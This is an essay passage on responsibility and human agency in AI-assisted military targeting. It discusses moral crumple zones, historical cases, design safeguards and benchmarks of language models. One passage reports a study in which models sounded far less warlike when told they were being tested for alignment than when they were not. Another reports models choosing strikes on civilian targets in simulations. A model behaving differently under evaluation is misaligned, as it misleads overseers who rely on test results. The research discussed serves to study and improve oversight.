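When nobody is guilty of a crime, the public may still want someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in automated systems the blame often falls on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by absorbing blame for something he or she had little power to control.

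Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error on its front page. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that other people designed the control room and managers had ignored problems with a clogged pipe for weeks.

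Elish also describes the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can occur together. Even if nobody deserves the blame for the six labourers' deaths, people will still look for someone to blame, and Brandt is easy to find. The log shows her name and the exact time she approved the strike. It may contain nothing about the person who set the software's threshold two years earlier. Filler argues that detailed records can make it easier to hold commanders to account, but a log that records only the final approval makes it easiest to blame Brandt.

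Elish's cases are all civilian. Since war crimes usually require intent or recklessness, Brandt is more likely to lose her career than to go to prison. We could judge whether that would be fair by imagining other competent officers in her place, with the same screen and 20 seconds to decide. She deserves some blame if most of them would have noticed the grain, but if most would have approved the strike, removing her does nothing to protect the next group of labourers.

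### Bode's account of distributed agency

Elish, like most people in this debate, asks how much control the human had. Bode questions whether one can separate the human's actions from the machine's. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* (2024), an article for the legal website Opinio Juris, Bode and Nadibaidze argued that working with AI introduces distributed agency into military decisions. Bode later set out the idea in more detail.

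In actor-network theory, which sociologists of science developed in the 1980s, agency lies in the relations between people and things. These sociologists use the word "actant" for "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". A speed bump is an actant, for example, because it makes drivers slow down, as a police officer might.

In Brandt's case, the software lets her search far more images than she could look at herself, but it gives her no context, such as that it is harvest time. Bode places ways of working with AI on a scale from human to machine agency. Brandt's work falls near the human end if she treats the software's label as a tip and examines the warehouse herself, and near the machine end if she confirms the label in 20 seconds. Bode suggests that armed forces map their practices on this scale and watch how they shift. A shift towards the machine end may matter little when the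 software sorts data, but much more when it nominates targets.

Other researchers share Bode's doubts about treating human and machine agency as separate. *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper, calls that contrast simplistic and says agency remains under-theorised in research on military AI.

### Does spreading agency excuse people?

Brandt's lawyer could use this theory to argue that if half the agency was in the machine, Brandt bears only half the responsibility, and that nobody can punish a machine for the other half.

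This doesn't follow, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people. If two soldiers push a prisoner off a roof together, each is fully responsible for the murder. And something can take part in an event without being responsible for it. The wind affects where a bomb lands, so it is an actant by the theory's definition, but it bears no responsibility and does not reduce the pilot's.

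Software can also reduce Brandt's blame by leaving her without the knowledge or time she needs. That lack gives her an excuse, but the machine has not taken over any of her responsibility. The people who designed the screen and set the pace may deserve more blame because she deserves less.

Bode does not want to excuse anyone, and writes that recognising distributed agency does not mean giving up the demand for high-quality human agency. Bode notes that law and justice are built around human accountability, and shares Elish's worry that others will still treat people like Brandt as the main decision-makers when those people have little agency left. At the Geneva meeting in June 2026, Bode pointed to draft UN text on autonomous weapons that includes measures to promote human responsibility and accountability.

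Still, the phrase "machine agency" makes the lawyer's misreading easy. Bode's account is useful for investigating why a strike went wrong because it directs attention to the whole arrangement, not only to the last person to act. For deciding who must answer for the strike, it is clearer to say that the software influenced Brandt and to keep the word "agency" for people.

### Schwarz's argument that moral agency itself weakens

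All these accounts assume that people could take responsibility if others assigned it properly. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that AI targeting systems leave people able to take it. This doubt applies to weapons with a human in the loop, including systems such as Maven that suggest targets for a person to approve.

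Schwarz distinguishes having responsibility from taking it. An army can give Brandt responsibility by writing her name beside each strike. To take responsibility, she has to see herself as a moral agent among other people, know enough to foresee what may happen, and reach the decision in a way that is her own.

Schwarz thinks these systems undermine this because people are prone to automation bias, tend to ignore missing evidence, and tend to treat the machine as an expert with intentions of its own. But the machine may work in ways they would never guess. For example, researchers found that a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background. If a human commander gave Brandt a doubtful order, she might know his prejudices and have some idea of when to challenge him, but she has no such knowledge of the software.

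The other difficulty is time, because a system that recommends what to do next creates a sense of urgency that pushes people towards acting rather than deliberating. Schwarz fears that officers could lose the skill of moral judgement over the years. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with a system might help, but adds that frequent software updates could keep operators from forming an accurate picture of how it works.

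In a later essay, *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) goes further, calling AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". Schwarz also argues that these systems turn everyone involved into an object, reducing the people on the screen to data points and making the officer part of the machinery that processes them.

*The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin *re* (again) and *spondere* (to pledge). Schwarz argues that being responsible means answering to somebody, which requires treating the people affected by an attack as human beings. Schwarz criticises work on "responsible AI" for focusing on whether systems comply with the law, since lawful acts can still be wrong, and suggests asking instead whether what armed forces are doing now is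 likely to lead to a more violent future.

In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) also worry that AI's apparent precision can hide moral disengagement. But they would authorise systems that give clear, explainable reasons for their actions, so they evidently think better design can help.

### The reply from military history

Filler's chapter contains the best reply to Schwarz. Weapons have let people kill from a distance since long-range artillery, and commanders have remained responsible throughout. Commanders who have no time to deliberate at the moment of attack can deliberate beforehand, when they decide what the system may attack and within what limits. Filler also argues that distance need not make people indifferent. Drone crews who watch people for long periods often feel close to them and suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they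 feel was wrong. They would be unlikely to suffer this way if they had lost their moral agency.

The drone crews are good evidence that people can care about someone they see only on a screen. But a crew may watch a man for days before killing him, while Brandt sees a label on a building for 20 seconds. The crews' experience therefore supports Schwarz's claim that moral judgement takes time and attention to particular people, though it also shows that technology doesn't always take these away.

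Schwarz's account of the cause is weaker. Schwarz presents no measurements showing that targeting software has made officers worse at moral judgement, and traces the habit of treating people as numbers to the Cold War. The habit may therefore come from how armed forces organise large-scale killing, with or without AI. Filler also accepts that officers may lose moral skill if checklists and prompts replace their judgement, but expects disciplined leaders to prevent it. It is hard to rely on leaders for this when some want 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

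Filler's solution also leaves out something Schwarz thinks essential. If a labourer's widow asks why her husband died, a colonel who takes responsibility for deploying the software can tell her that it had passed its tests and was right nine times out of ten. That may justify using the software, but it doesn't explain her husband's death. Nobody who approved the strike had looked closely enough at the warehouse to know that anyone worked there.

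## Whether human agency makes the use of force safer or more lawful

A careful officer can explain a strike that turns out to be a terrible mistake, but accurate software might avoid the mistake, even if nobody can say how. The widow of a labourer killed in such a strike may want an explanation, but she would surely rather have her husband alive. Whether a person should make the decision therefore depends on what that person is meant to achieve, such as preventing mistakes or being able to explain them.

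### Four reasons for wanting a person

Davidovic (2023) points out in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that people often demand human control without saying what it is for. Davidovic's later paper on AI agents names four purposes: safety, the attribution of responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. Each requires a person to be involved at a different point.

If the purpose of human involvement is safety, a person should decide at the point where they prevent the most mistakes, which only measurement can identify. That might be the final approval or, for a missile defence system that has to react in seconds, only the decision to switch it on. If the purpose is to assign responsibility, an armed force has more freedom to choose who is responsible and at what stage. Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear, so an army could make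 one colonel responsible for every strike in a district. On most accounts, respecting the target's dignity requires a person to make a real decision at the last step before the death.

Institutional stability means keeping people's trust in the institution, which may require only the appearance of control. A backup driver in a self-driving vehicle can reassure pedestrians without reducing accidents. In war, institutional stability is the least attractive of the four purposes, because a military that only needs to appear in control has a reason to hide how little its officers decide.

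Suppose an army tests its software for a year and then lets it attack warehouses without further approval. If the software is good, fewer labourers in the warehouses may die than if officers chose the targets, and the general who ordered its use can answer for it. But nobody has weighed the lives of the people in any particular warehouse. If an officer instead has an hour for each warehouse but is worse than the software at telling grain from rockets, a person considers every labourer, but more of them die. If she has only 20 seconds, the log contains her name and visitors see her at the screen, but her review does almost nothing for the labourers.

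### The case for relying on people less

In August 2009 a platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. The platoon leader authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls immediately telling the commander that the decision and the responsibility belonged to the platoon leader. It was very clear who was responsible, but that did not prevent the injuries.

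Ramos was exhausted and under fire, and the Marines at Haditha had just lost a comrade. Software doesn't get tired, fear for its life or want revenge, and it might also be better at recognising a grain store. If officers attack the wrong building in 8 of every 100 strikes and software would do so in 3, insisting that officers decide means 50 more attacks on wrong buildings in every 1,000 strikes, which anyone who still insists on it has to justify to the families of the people inside.

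Human approval can also do harm by making other safeguards seem less urgent. A contractor who expects an officer to catch errors has less reason to remove them, and a minister who can say that a human always decides has an easy answer to questions about error rates. In her argument about agents that fuse data, Davidovic says human judgement cannot do its job in some parts of targeting, and she calls human sign-off there "window-dressing". She advises governments to stop treating it as the central safeguard in those parts. She also recommends better tests, including tests of people and machines working together, and technical limits on the agents. Where governments do keep human judgement, she says they should decide how far removed from the outcome it may be, based on its purpose.

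She considers a ban on such agents for data fusion and battle management, but rejects it as unrealistic. Her advice doesn't apply to all military AI, since she accepts that people can reduce the risks of software that only recognises objects. An essay from the Hoover Institution similarly argues that control of autonomous weapons may be nearly impossible at the moment of use, but that people have a good deal of it earlier, when they design and test the weapons and train the users.

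The accuracy argument holds if its factual premise is true, but little public evidence supports that premise. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, call the evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties poor and contested. They cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That figure can't show whether AI increased or reduced civilian deaths, because nobody knows how many people would have died in a similar campaign without it.

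The Pentagon reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that this figure does not measure whether the information became more accurate. During 2025 the Pentagon also cut the staff of its centre for protecting civilians from roughly 40 people to nine.

Even software that makes fewer mistakes per strike could kill more civilians, because it makes more strikes possible. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If a force attacked them all, the error rates above would produce 8 wrong strikes a year with the human process and about 550 with the AI. The correct strikes would also do far more damage in total. International humanitarian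 law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require a force to attack every one it finds. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany worry that forces held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything, and that AI removes this limit.

As Shereshevsky says, it is an open question whether armies without such software would destroy much less in a bitter urban war. Even if they would, that would be an argument for restraint more than for human agency. People's slowness can save lives without any judgement on their part, and a daily limit on strikes could have the same effect.

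### Evaluation, dignity and the power to refuse

The accuracy argument assumes that a strike can be classified as right or wrong, like a label on a photograph. That is reasonable for the question of whether a building contains rockets, but not for the question of whether an attack is proportionate. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models know military rules, includes a question about an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules of proportionality and precautions, so a model can choose it every time without being able to judge whether 15 deaths are excessive.

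*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting quantification logic* traces the habit of quantifying targeting decisions from the Vietnam War to current AI. It warns that relying too heavily on computation can displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires. A formula could treat similar cases more consistently than officers do, but whoever chooses its weights has to decide in advance how to weigh lives. An officer can make that decision after learning who is near the target, which is an advantage only if she has time to find out.

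Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions feasible. If a system could show Brandt the families beside the warehouse, she may have a legal duty to consult it.

The argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) distinguish the objection that machines cannot yet apply the laws of war, which better software could answer, from the objection that a machine should never control a person's life and death, however advanced it is. The Holy See is among those who have made the second objection.

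Many people would object if a court convicted defendants by a statistical formula, even if the formula made fewer mistakes than juries, because they think a defendant is owed consideration by a person. The comparison with air strikes is rough, but someone about to die in one has at least as much at stake as a defendant.

But if dignity requires a person to consider each individual who may die, most artillery fire violates it, because gunners rarely know whom their shells will hit. If it requires only that a person choose to attack the area, someone who uses an autonomous weapon may meet that requirement too. The labourers might also care more about surviving than about whether a person had considered their lives. Dignity is a good reason to have a person weigh the lives at stake when people and software are about equally accurate, but it is much harder to accept as a reason when relying on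 a person would kill more of the people whose dignity is in question.

With decision support, an army often doesn't have to choose between a person's judgment and the software's. A person who can only approve or refuse proposed strikes can protect people in wrongly targeted buildings by catching some of the software's mistakes, even if she would have picked targets less accurately herself. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 30 are wrong. If Brandt catches a third of the mistakes, she prevents 10 wrong strikes. She may also refuse 50 good strikes, which would harm her own side and anyone the enemy's rockets then hit.

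Software could have the same power over her. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) discusses the inverse of human control, in which AI controls people who decide under stress. Suppose an attack needs both Brandt and the software to agree, and that out of every 100 wrong targets, Brandt would approve 20 and the software 10. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 2. If both rely on the same outdated record, as people and software may have done at Minab, Brandt could approve all 10 that the software does.

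People seem willing to refuse strikes in some conditions. In an experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from a decision-support system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias. This suggests that automation bias is not inevitable, but it is only one study, and its participants did not face a superior demanding more targets.

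### The airliner and the false warning

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The cruiser's crew misread data from the ship's Aegis combat system and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

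The crew's mistake was closer to misreading a machine that was right than to overruling it, though people often describe it as overruling. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed, according to *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers made the final decision, but he based it on what a frightened crew told him. The Pentagon planned to change the displays as well as test operators psychologically, according to *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, so it evidently thought better displays could make such mistakes less likely.

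Having people decide didn't lead to punishment either. The Pentagon found no negligence and disciplined nobody. A memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even directs the head of US Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

Five years earlier, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, had distrusted the new system, and had received no confirmation from ground radar. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

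Unlike Rogers, Petrov knew something about the weaknesses of his system, had a separate source to compare it with, and was not in the middle of a gunfight. These conditions may explain more about the outcomes than the fact that both men were human. Engineers could also have built some of Petrov's reasoning into the warning system, for instance by requiring radar confirmation before it reported an attack. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. The Gulf case complicates that division, because the *Vincennes* crew made their mistake about an aircraft in a marked corridor.

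Two cases can't show whether people make the use of force safer. The machine's data was right in one case and its warning was wrong in the other, so always trusting the machine would have failed once, as would always trusting the person. Both cases are famous because they are extreme. Nobody has counted the airliners that crews correctly left alone, or the real threats that officers wrongly dismissed. The outcome if Petrov had reported an attack is also uncertain, because he could not launch missiles himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

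Even a full count of errors might mislead, because it would ignore how much harm each one did. If human checks caused ten disasters the size of Flight 655 over half a century but prevented one nuclear war, they would have saved millions of lives despite causing more errors than they prevented.

### How AI models handle legal limits

Researchers have begun to measure how language models behave in simulated military decisions. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had very different results in three of these tests.

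In the simplest test, Mavi and two colleagues gave eight models 322 requests for help in breaking international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent and most of the others refused more than 90 per cent, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns and colleagues set 519 multiple-choice questions on US military law and ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for the highest score, 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

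Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of a war. In each, one AI model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country each turn. GPT-4o ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target in about a third of its 30 simulations. Llama 3.1, from 2024, did so in two thirds of its simulations, and Gemini 2.5, from 2025, in one sixth. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose as the simulations went on.

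A model can therefore recognise an unlawful order and state the rule correctly, yet still choose an unlawful strike when nobody draws attention to the law. The setup probably made this more likely, as Drinkall acknowledges. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, and five of those targeted places such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Civilian strikes were also a small share of the models' actions, though their rarity would not excuse them. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 per simulation, out of up to 252 actions.

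Newer models do better in some respects. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to recommend a course of action, and the researchers counted how often their recommendations complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31.0 to 38.5 per cent, and compressing one of them to save memory lowered its rate from 31.0 to 7.5. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

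The ranking of the top models is less certain than their decimal scores suggest. Three language models judged the answers using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also being tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, each judge agreed with human experts in 23 to 25 cases. Errors of that size are as large as the gaps between the best models, though taking a majority vote of the judges may have reduced them. The gap between the large and small models is far too big for judging errors to explain.

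When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the intelligence with contradictory reports, the decision-quality score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict instead of becoming more cautious. Petrov, by contrast, treated the disagreement between the radar and the satellites as a reason for caution.

Models may also behave better in a test than in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The half of the 12,800 answers that came from prompts with no mention of a test averaged 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model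 became less willing. The most important factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, but the result gives reason to doubt that a model with a high legal score in a test would do as well in a real command post.

Developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes. A more serious limitation is that none of the tests gave military officers the same task, so a score of 92 per cent could be better or worse than a tired officer's. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test officers alone, software alone and both together, at the pace of a real campaign, and count the lawful strikes they refuse as well as the unlawful ones they approve.

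## Designs and rules meant to preserve human agency

Until researchers compare officers alone, software alone and the two together under realistic conditions, armed forces must choose their screens, procedures and training without knowing which combination leads to the fewest mistakes. Suppose Major Brandt's army wants to change its targeting cell after the strike that killed six labourers. It could help her understand more before she approves a strike, help her decide in the time she has, or make sure her refusal stops the attack. Nearly all the ways to do any of these require more time or more staff.

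### Helping officers understand

The simplest change is to put a date and a source beside each fact. A note such as "building last checked in 2019" takes a second to read, and at Minab it might have given someone a reason to look again. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit also recommends that screens show which pieces of data led a system to propose a target. If Brandt had seen that the main evidence was trucks arriving at night, she or someone who knew the district might have considered that the trucks were there for the harvest.

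*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent maintains the picture of the battle from one shift to the next. The agent passes on both what the sensors observed and what it inferred, without marking which is which. By the third shift, the observation "trucks arrived at 2 a.m." and the inference "rocket transport" look like the same kind of fact. A screen can show the difference only if the software recorded it when making the inference.

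In the research that Richard and colleagues review, transparency tends to improve operators' awareness of the situation and their performance, though some displays add to their mental load. Explanations can increase over-reliance when they only make an output seem more plausible. For example, an officer may be more likely to accept a wrong label when a well-written reason appears beside it.

Warnings also become less effective when they are common. If 600 of 1,000 targets carry an old date, officers will soon stop noticing the dates. The army could instead lock every old entry until someone rechecks it. If each recheck takes five minutes, ten people could finish all 600 in five hours.

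Stating uncertainty usefully is harder than adding a percentage. Captain Hale misread a score of 92 because nobody had told her what it measured. She would have learned more from a line such as "of the last 100 warehouses with this score in this district, 27 held rockets". But an army can't produce that figure if it bombs what the software flags and never inspects the ruins. A figure from last winter would also mislead Hale at harvest time.

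Training doesn't slow the decision itself. The AutoPractices participants want officers to practise with ambiguous cases and failures, and to train again whenever the software changes. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't prove one. Richard and colleagues add that one course is not enough for systems that keep adapting, because the operator's idea of how the system behaves goes out of date. If a vendor updates the software every two weeks and each update needs a day of training, every officer will train for 26 days a year, about a tenth of the working year. Updating less often might serve officers better, even if the older version is slightly less accurate.

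### Helping officers decide

At a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) recommended that people who use AI systems have the chance to cross-check their outputs against other data and intelligence. Bode thinks this would also protect the users' skills. The other source has to be independent, so a report an analyst wrote after seeing the software's label doesn't count as a cross-check.

A closer look at one report stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, but checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. The AutoPractices participants suggest matching the amount of human intervention to the risk. A radar station in an empty desert might need one look, while a warehouse beside a block of flats might need an independent source and two reviewers. The weak point is how targets are sorted by risk. If software assigns the risk levels using the same old record that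 lists a school as a barracks, it will rate the school as low-risk.

Another procedure is to have Brandt look at the images and write down "rockets", "grain" or "can't tell" before the software shows its label. She can then compare the label with her own judgement. The nine-country and West Point experiments both collected a first answer this way, but neither had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the procedure helps. It could also backfire, since an officer who has already written "rockets" may dismiss a correct label of "grain".

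US Army leaders hope that a cell of 20 people can handle 1,000 targets an hour, which gives each person 72 seconds per target. If a first judgement adds 60 seconds, the cell's output falls to about 545 targets an hour. Restoring the original pace would take 37 people, still less than a fiftieth of the staff of the 2003 cell that Maven's users matched. The measure therefore mainly requires 17 more officers. The added time matters only for targets that will disappear within the extra minute, and officers can avoid even that delay by looking at the images while the software is still processing them.

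Showing alternatives most directly addresses the problem of the one-option screen. In the AutoPractices Project's *Map of Practices* (2025), a working document that preceded the toolkit, participants objected to systems that reduce people's decisions to a veto or nominal approval. The finished toolkit recommends screens with several courses of action and warns against nudging people towards one of them. It also recommends preselecting information to avoid overload without limiting the choices on display, but these two aims conflict because software that preselects plans has to leave some out.

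A short list with reserved places could ease the conflict. One place would go to the plan that endangers the fewest civilians, one to the plan the commander can call off latest, and one to waiting. Brandt might then see a small bomb tonight, an attack on the trucks at dawn, and six more hours of watching. If the software had no plan for one of the places, that place would stay empty on the screen, and she would know to ask her staff. Such a rule would also keep French and Lindsay's option generator from offering three versions of one bombing.

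The experimental support for such a list is indirect. Players of the forest-fire game did best when software removed the poor moves and left them a short list, but the researchers did not test whether the remaining moves should differ in kind. More plans also create more chances for error. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate AI agents plan the supplies, the strikes and the reconnaissance. Each part is sound on its own, but the parts assume different timelines and troop positions. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts when they coordinated their plans, but the software has replaced those exchanges.

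### Making a refusal count

The AutoPractices participants want people to be able to slow a system down, override it or switch it off, and they suggest limits on the speed of decision-making. Extra time to intervene has some of the best evidence of the measures discussed here. Richard and colleagues report that in studies of people supervising remote vehicles or several objects at once, the time available to intervene is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience.

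The same researchers explain that the software's rate of production, not the size of the staff, determines how many items each officer has to monitor, so officers tend to have the least time for each item when the fighting is heaviest. An army could instead cap the number of proposals according to the size of its staff. If each of 20 officers needs four minutes per target, the system would release no more than 300 an hour. Officers would then have enough time without each having to defy their superiors to get it. The drawback is that some targets would escape, and the enemy may fire some of the rockets in the meantime.

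Recording dissent takes a minute or two and mostly helps afterward. The AutoPractices participants propose an equivalent of an aircraft's black box that would also record events from the viewpoint of the people involved. A log that showed Brandt's 20 seconds and the single plan on her screen would make it harder to blame her for everything. But the participants warn that documentation alone does not reduce risk. The analyst's note about the school at Minab was in effect a recorded objection, and it never reached the commanders. An objection would have more effect if it blocked approval until a named person had answered it. If commanders use the log to find officers who refuse too often, officers will soon record very few refusals.

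The last measure is a way for users to send feedback to the developers. If Brandt can tell them that harvest traffic triggers the label, they can correct the problem for every cell that uses the software. The participants advise reviewing such feedback before using it in an update, and they caution against applying lessons from one setting directly to another.

They don't discuss a further danger, that developers may treat approvals as confirmation that the proposals were correct. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and hurried officers approve 28 of them. If the next version learns from the approvals, it learns from 28 mistakes that appear to have passed a human check. Developers should count a proposal as correct only when somebody has established what was in the building. As with the records, the case for these channels rests on experience and common sense, not measured results.

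### The AutoPractices toolkit

Many of these measures appear in the AutoPractices toolkit, which groups 54 sets of practices into nine stages in the life of a system. The stages are pre-development decisions, research, procurement, testing, training, political and strategic considerations, operational command, use in combat, and a final review, after which an armed force may keep, change or retire the system. The stages can overlap or repeat.

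The paper makes four main recommendations based on the practices. The first is to set boundaries early, such as where a system may operate and against which kinds of target. The second is to keep developers, testers and users in communication throughout. The third is to educate and train everyone involved, including politicians and senior commanders. The fourth is for each organisation to work out its own steps for putting the practices into effect, since resources and circumstances differ.

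Of the 54 practices, 29 belong to the first four stages, before anyone learns to operate the system, and only six belong to the two stages of use. This follows from the participants' view that by the time a system is in use, it may be too late to preserve human agency.

The toolkit also labels each practice by the parts of human agency it supports. By these labels, 42 practices support understanding and 41 support deliberation, but only 27 support the ability to act. None of the seven practices in the training stage is labeled as supporting the ability to act, although officers presumably need practice in refusing as much as in reading a screen. An army that adopted the easiest half of the toolkit could end up with officers like Lund, who are well informed but whose refusals have no effect.

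The toolkit's evidence consists of the views of 49 participants from law, technology, the military, politics and ethics, and civil society. The authors describe them as representing all regions of the world. Each participant answered a survey, gave an interview or attended a workshop, and the 21 who attended workshops could comment on the draft. Survey respondents were asked for their top concerns and for activities that would help or harm human agency, but not for estimates of how much any activity helps. The authors tested none of the practices. They also assumed from the start that human agency ought to be strengthened, so the toolkit can't be used to settle whether it should be.

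Agreement between the toolkit and the wider literature is also weaker confirmation than it looks. The participants who agreed to be named include Jessica Dorsey, Arthur Holland Michel, Jack Shanahan and Nathan Wood, who had all already published on military AI, so their articles and the toolkit are not independent support. The toolkit is most useful as a list of things that experienced people think an armed force could forget.

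### Telling agency from nominal control

Brandt's cell might approve 97 per cent of the software's proposals. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so no one can tell from the figure alone which has happened. They recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording the reasons. Even with these records, an evaluator often can't know which rejections were right.

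An evaluator can remove much of the doubt by planting errors. For example, the evaluator could give each of two cells 200 proposals, 20 of which contain a deliberate mistake, such as a grain store labelled as a rocket depot.

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Sound proposals rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 135 of 180 (75%) |

The two cells catch the same number of errors, but the second rejects three quarters of everything, and its officers could get the same result by rejecting that share at random. An evaluator therefore needs both rows. The sample is also small, so 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent.

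Such a test can make a cell look better at catching mistakes than it is. Officers will probably look harder if they know an evaluator is watching, or if they meet one mistake in every ten files when the real rate is one in 200. The planted mistakes may also be easier to catch than real ones, since a trained analyst can spot grain in a photograph but not a family that appears in none of the material. The test belongs in exercises because, in a live operation, a planted error that slipped through could kill the people the test was meant to protect.

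Catching errors is only part of judgement, so an evaluator could also change one fact and see whether the decisions change. For example, 20 officers could review a strike on an isolated warehouse while another 20 review the same strike with families next door. If 18 of the first group and 17 of the second approve it, the families' presence made almost no difference. If only six of the second group approve it, someone in the process is considering the risk to civilians. That result could still mislead if the software prints the word "civilians" in red, because officers might have learned to refuse anything in red.

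Neither test covers the range of options. To test that, the evaluator could remove the safest plan from the list and count how many officers ask for it or work it out themselves. The power to act needs a separate test, in which an officer presses "reject" during an exercise without warning higher headquarters. If the simulated aircraft still drops its bomb, the officer lacks the power to stop the strike, however well they understand it.

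Simpler indicators are tempting because a computer can collect them, but each is easy to misread.

| Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Time spent on each target | An officer can spend an hour on a checklist that never asks who lives in the building |
| Share of proposals rejected | Superiors can set a quota, and officers can fill it with proposals they had no time to read |
| Number of options displayed | Ten options can be versions of one strike |
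| Written reasons for approval | Officers can paste the same sentence every time, or let software write it |
| Officers' own sense of control | People can feel free while choosing among nearly identical plans |
| Hours of training | The software may have changed since the course |

As a rough standard, the officers' control is nominal if approving everything automatically would produce the same results, even in tests with planted errors and changed facts. It is harder to define how much agency is enough, because a cell that catches three quarters of the errors might be acceptable when the targets are radar stations in the desert but not when they are near a hospital.

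Any passing result should also have an expiry date. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents undermine the assumptions behind many of them. An agent that stores memories can behave differently a month later, even if its version number hasn't changed. If an evaluator tested Brandt's cell in March, its people and AI may work together differently by the time they approve strikes in June. The review did not assess how to test human supervision, which requires experiments with people, but Richard and colleagues note that judging whether operators rely on a system appropriately requires a stable measure of its performance.

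### The UN text on autonomous weapons

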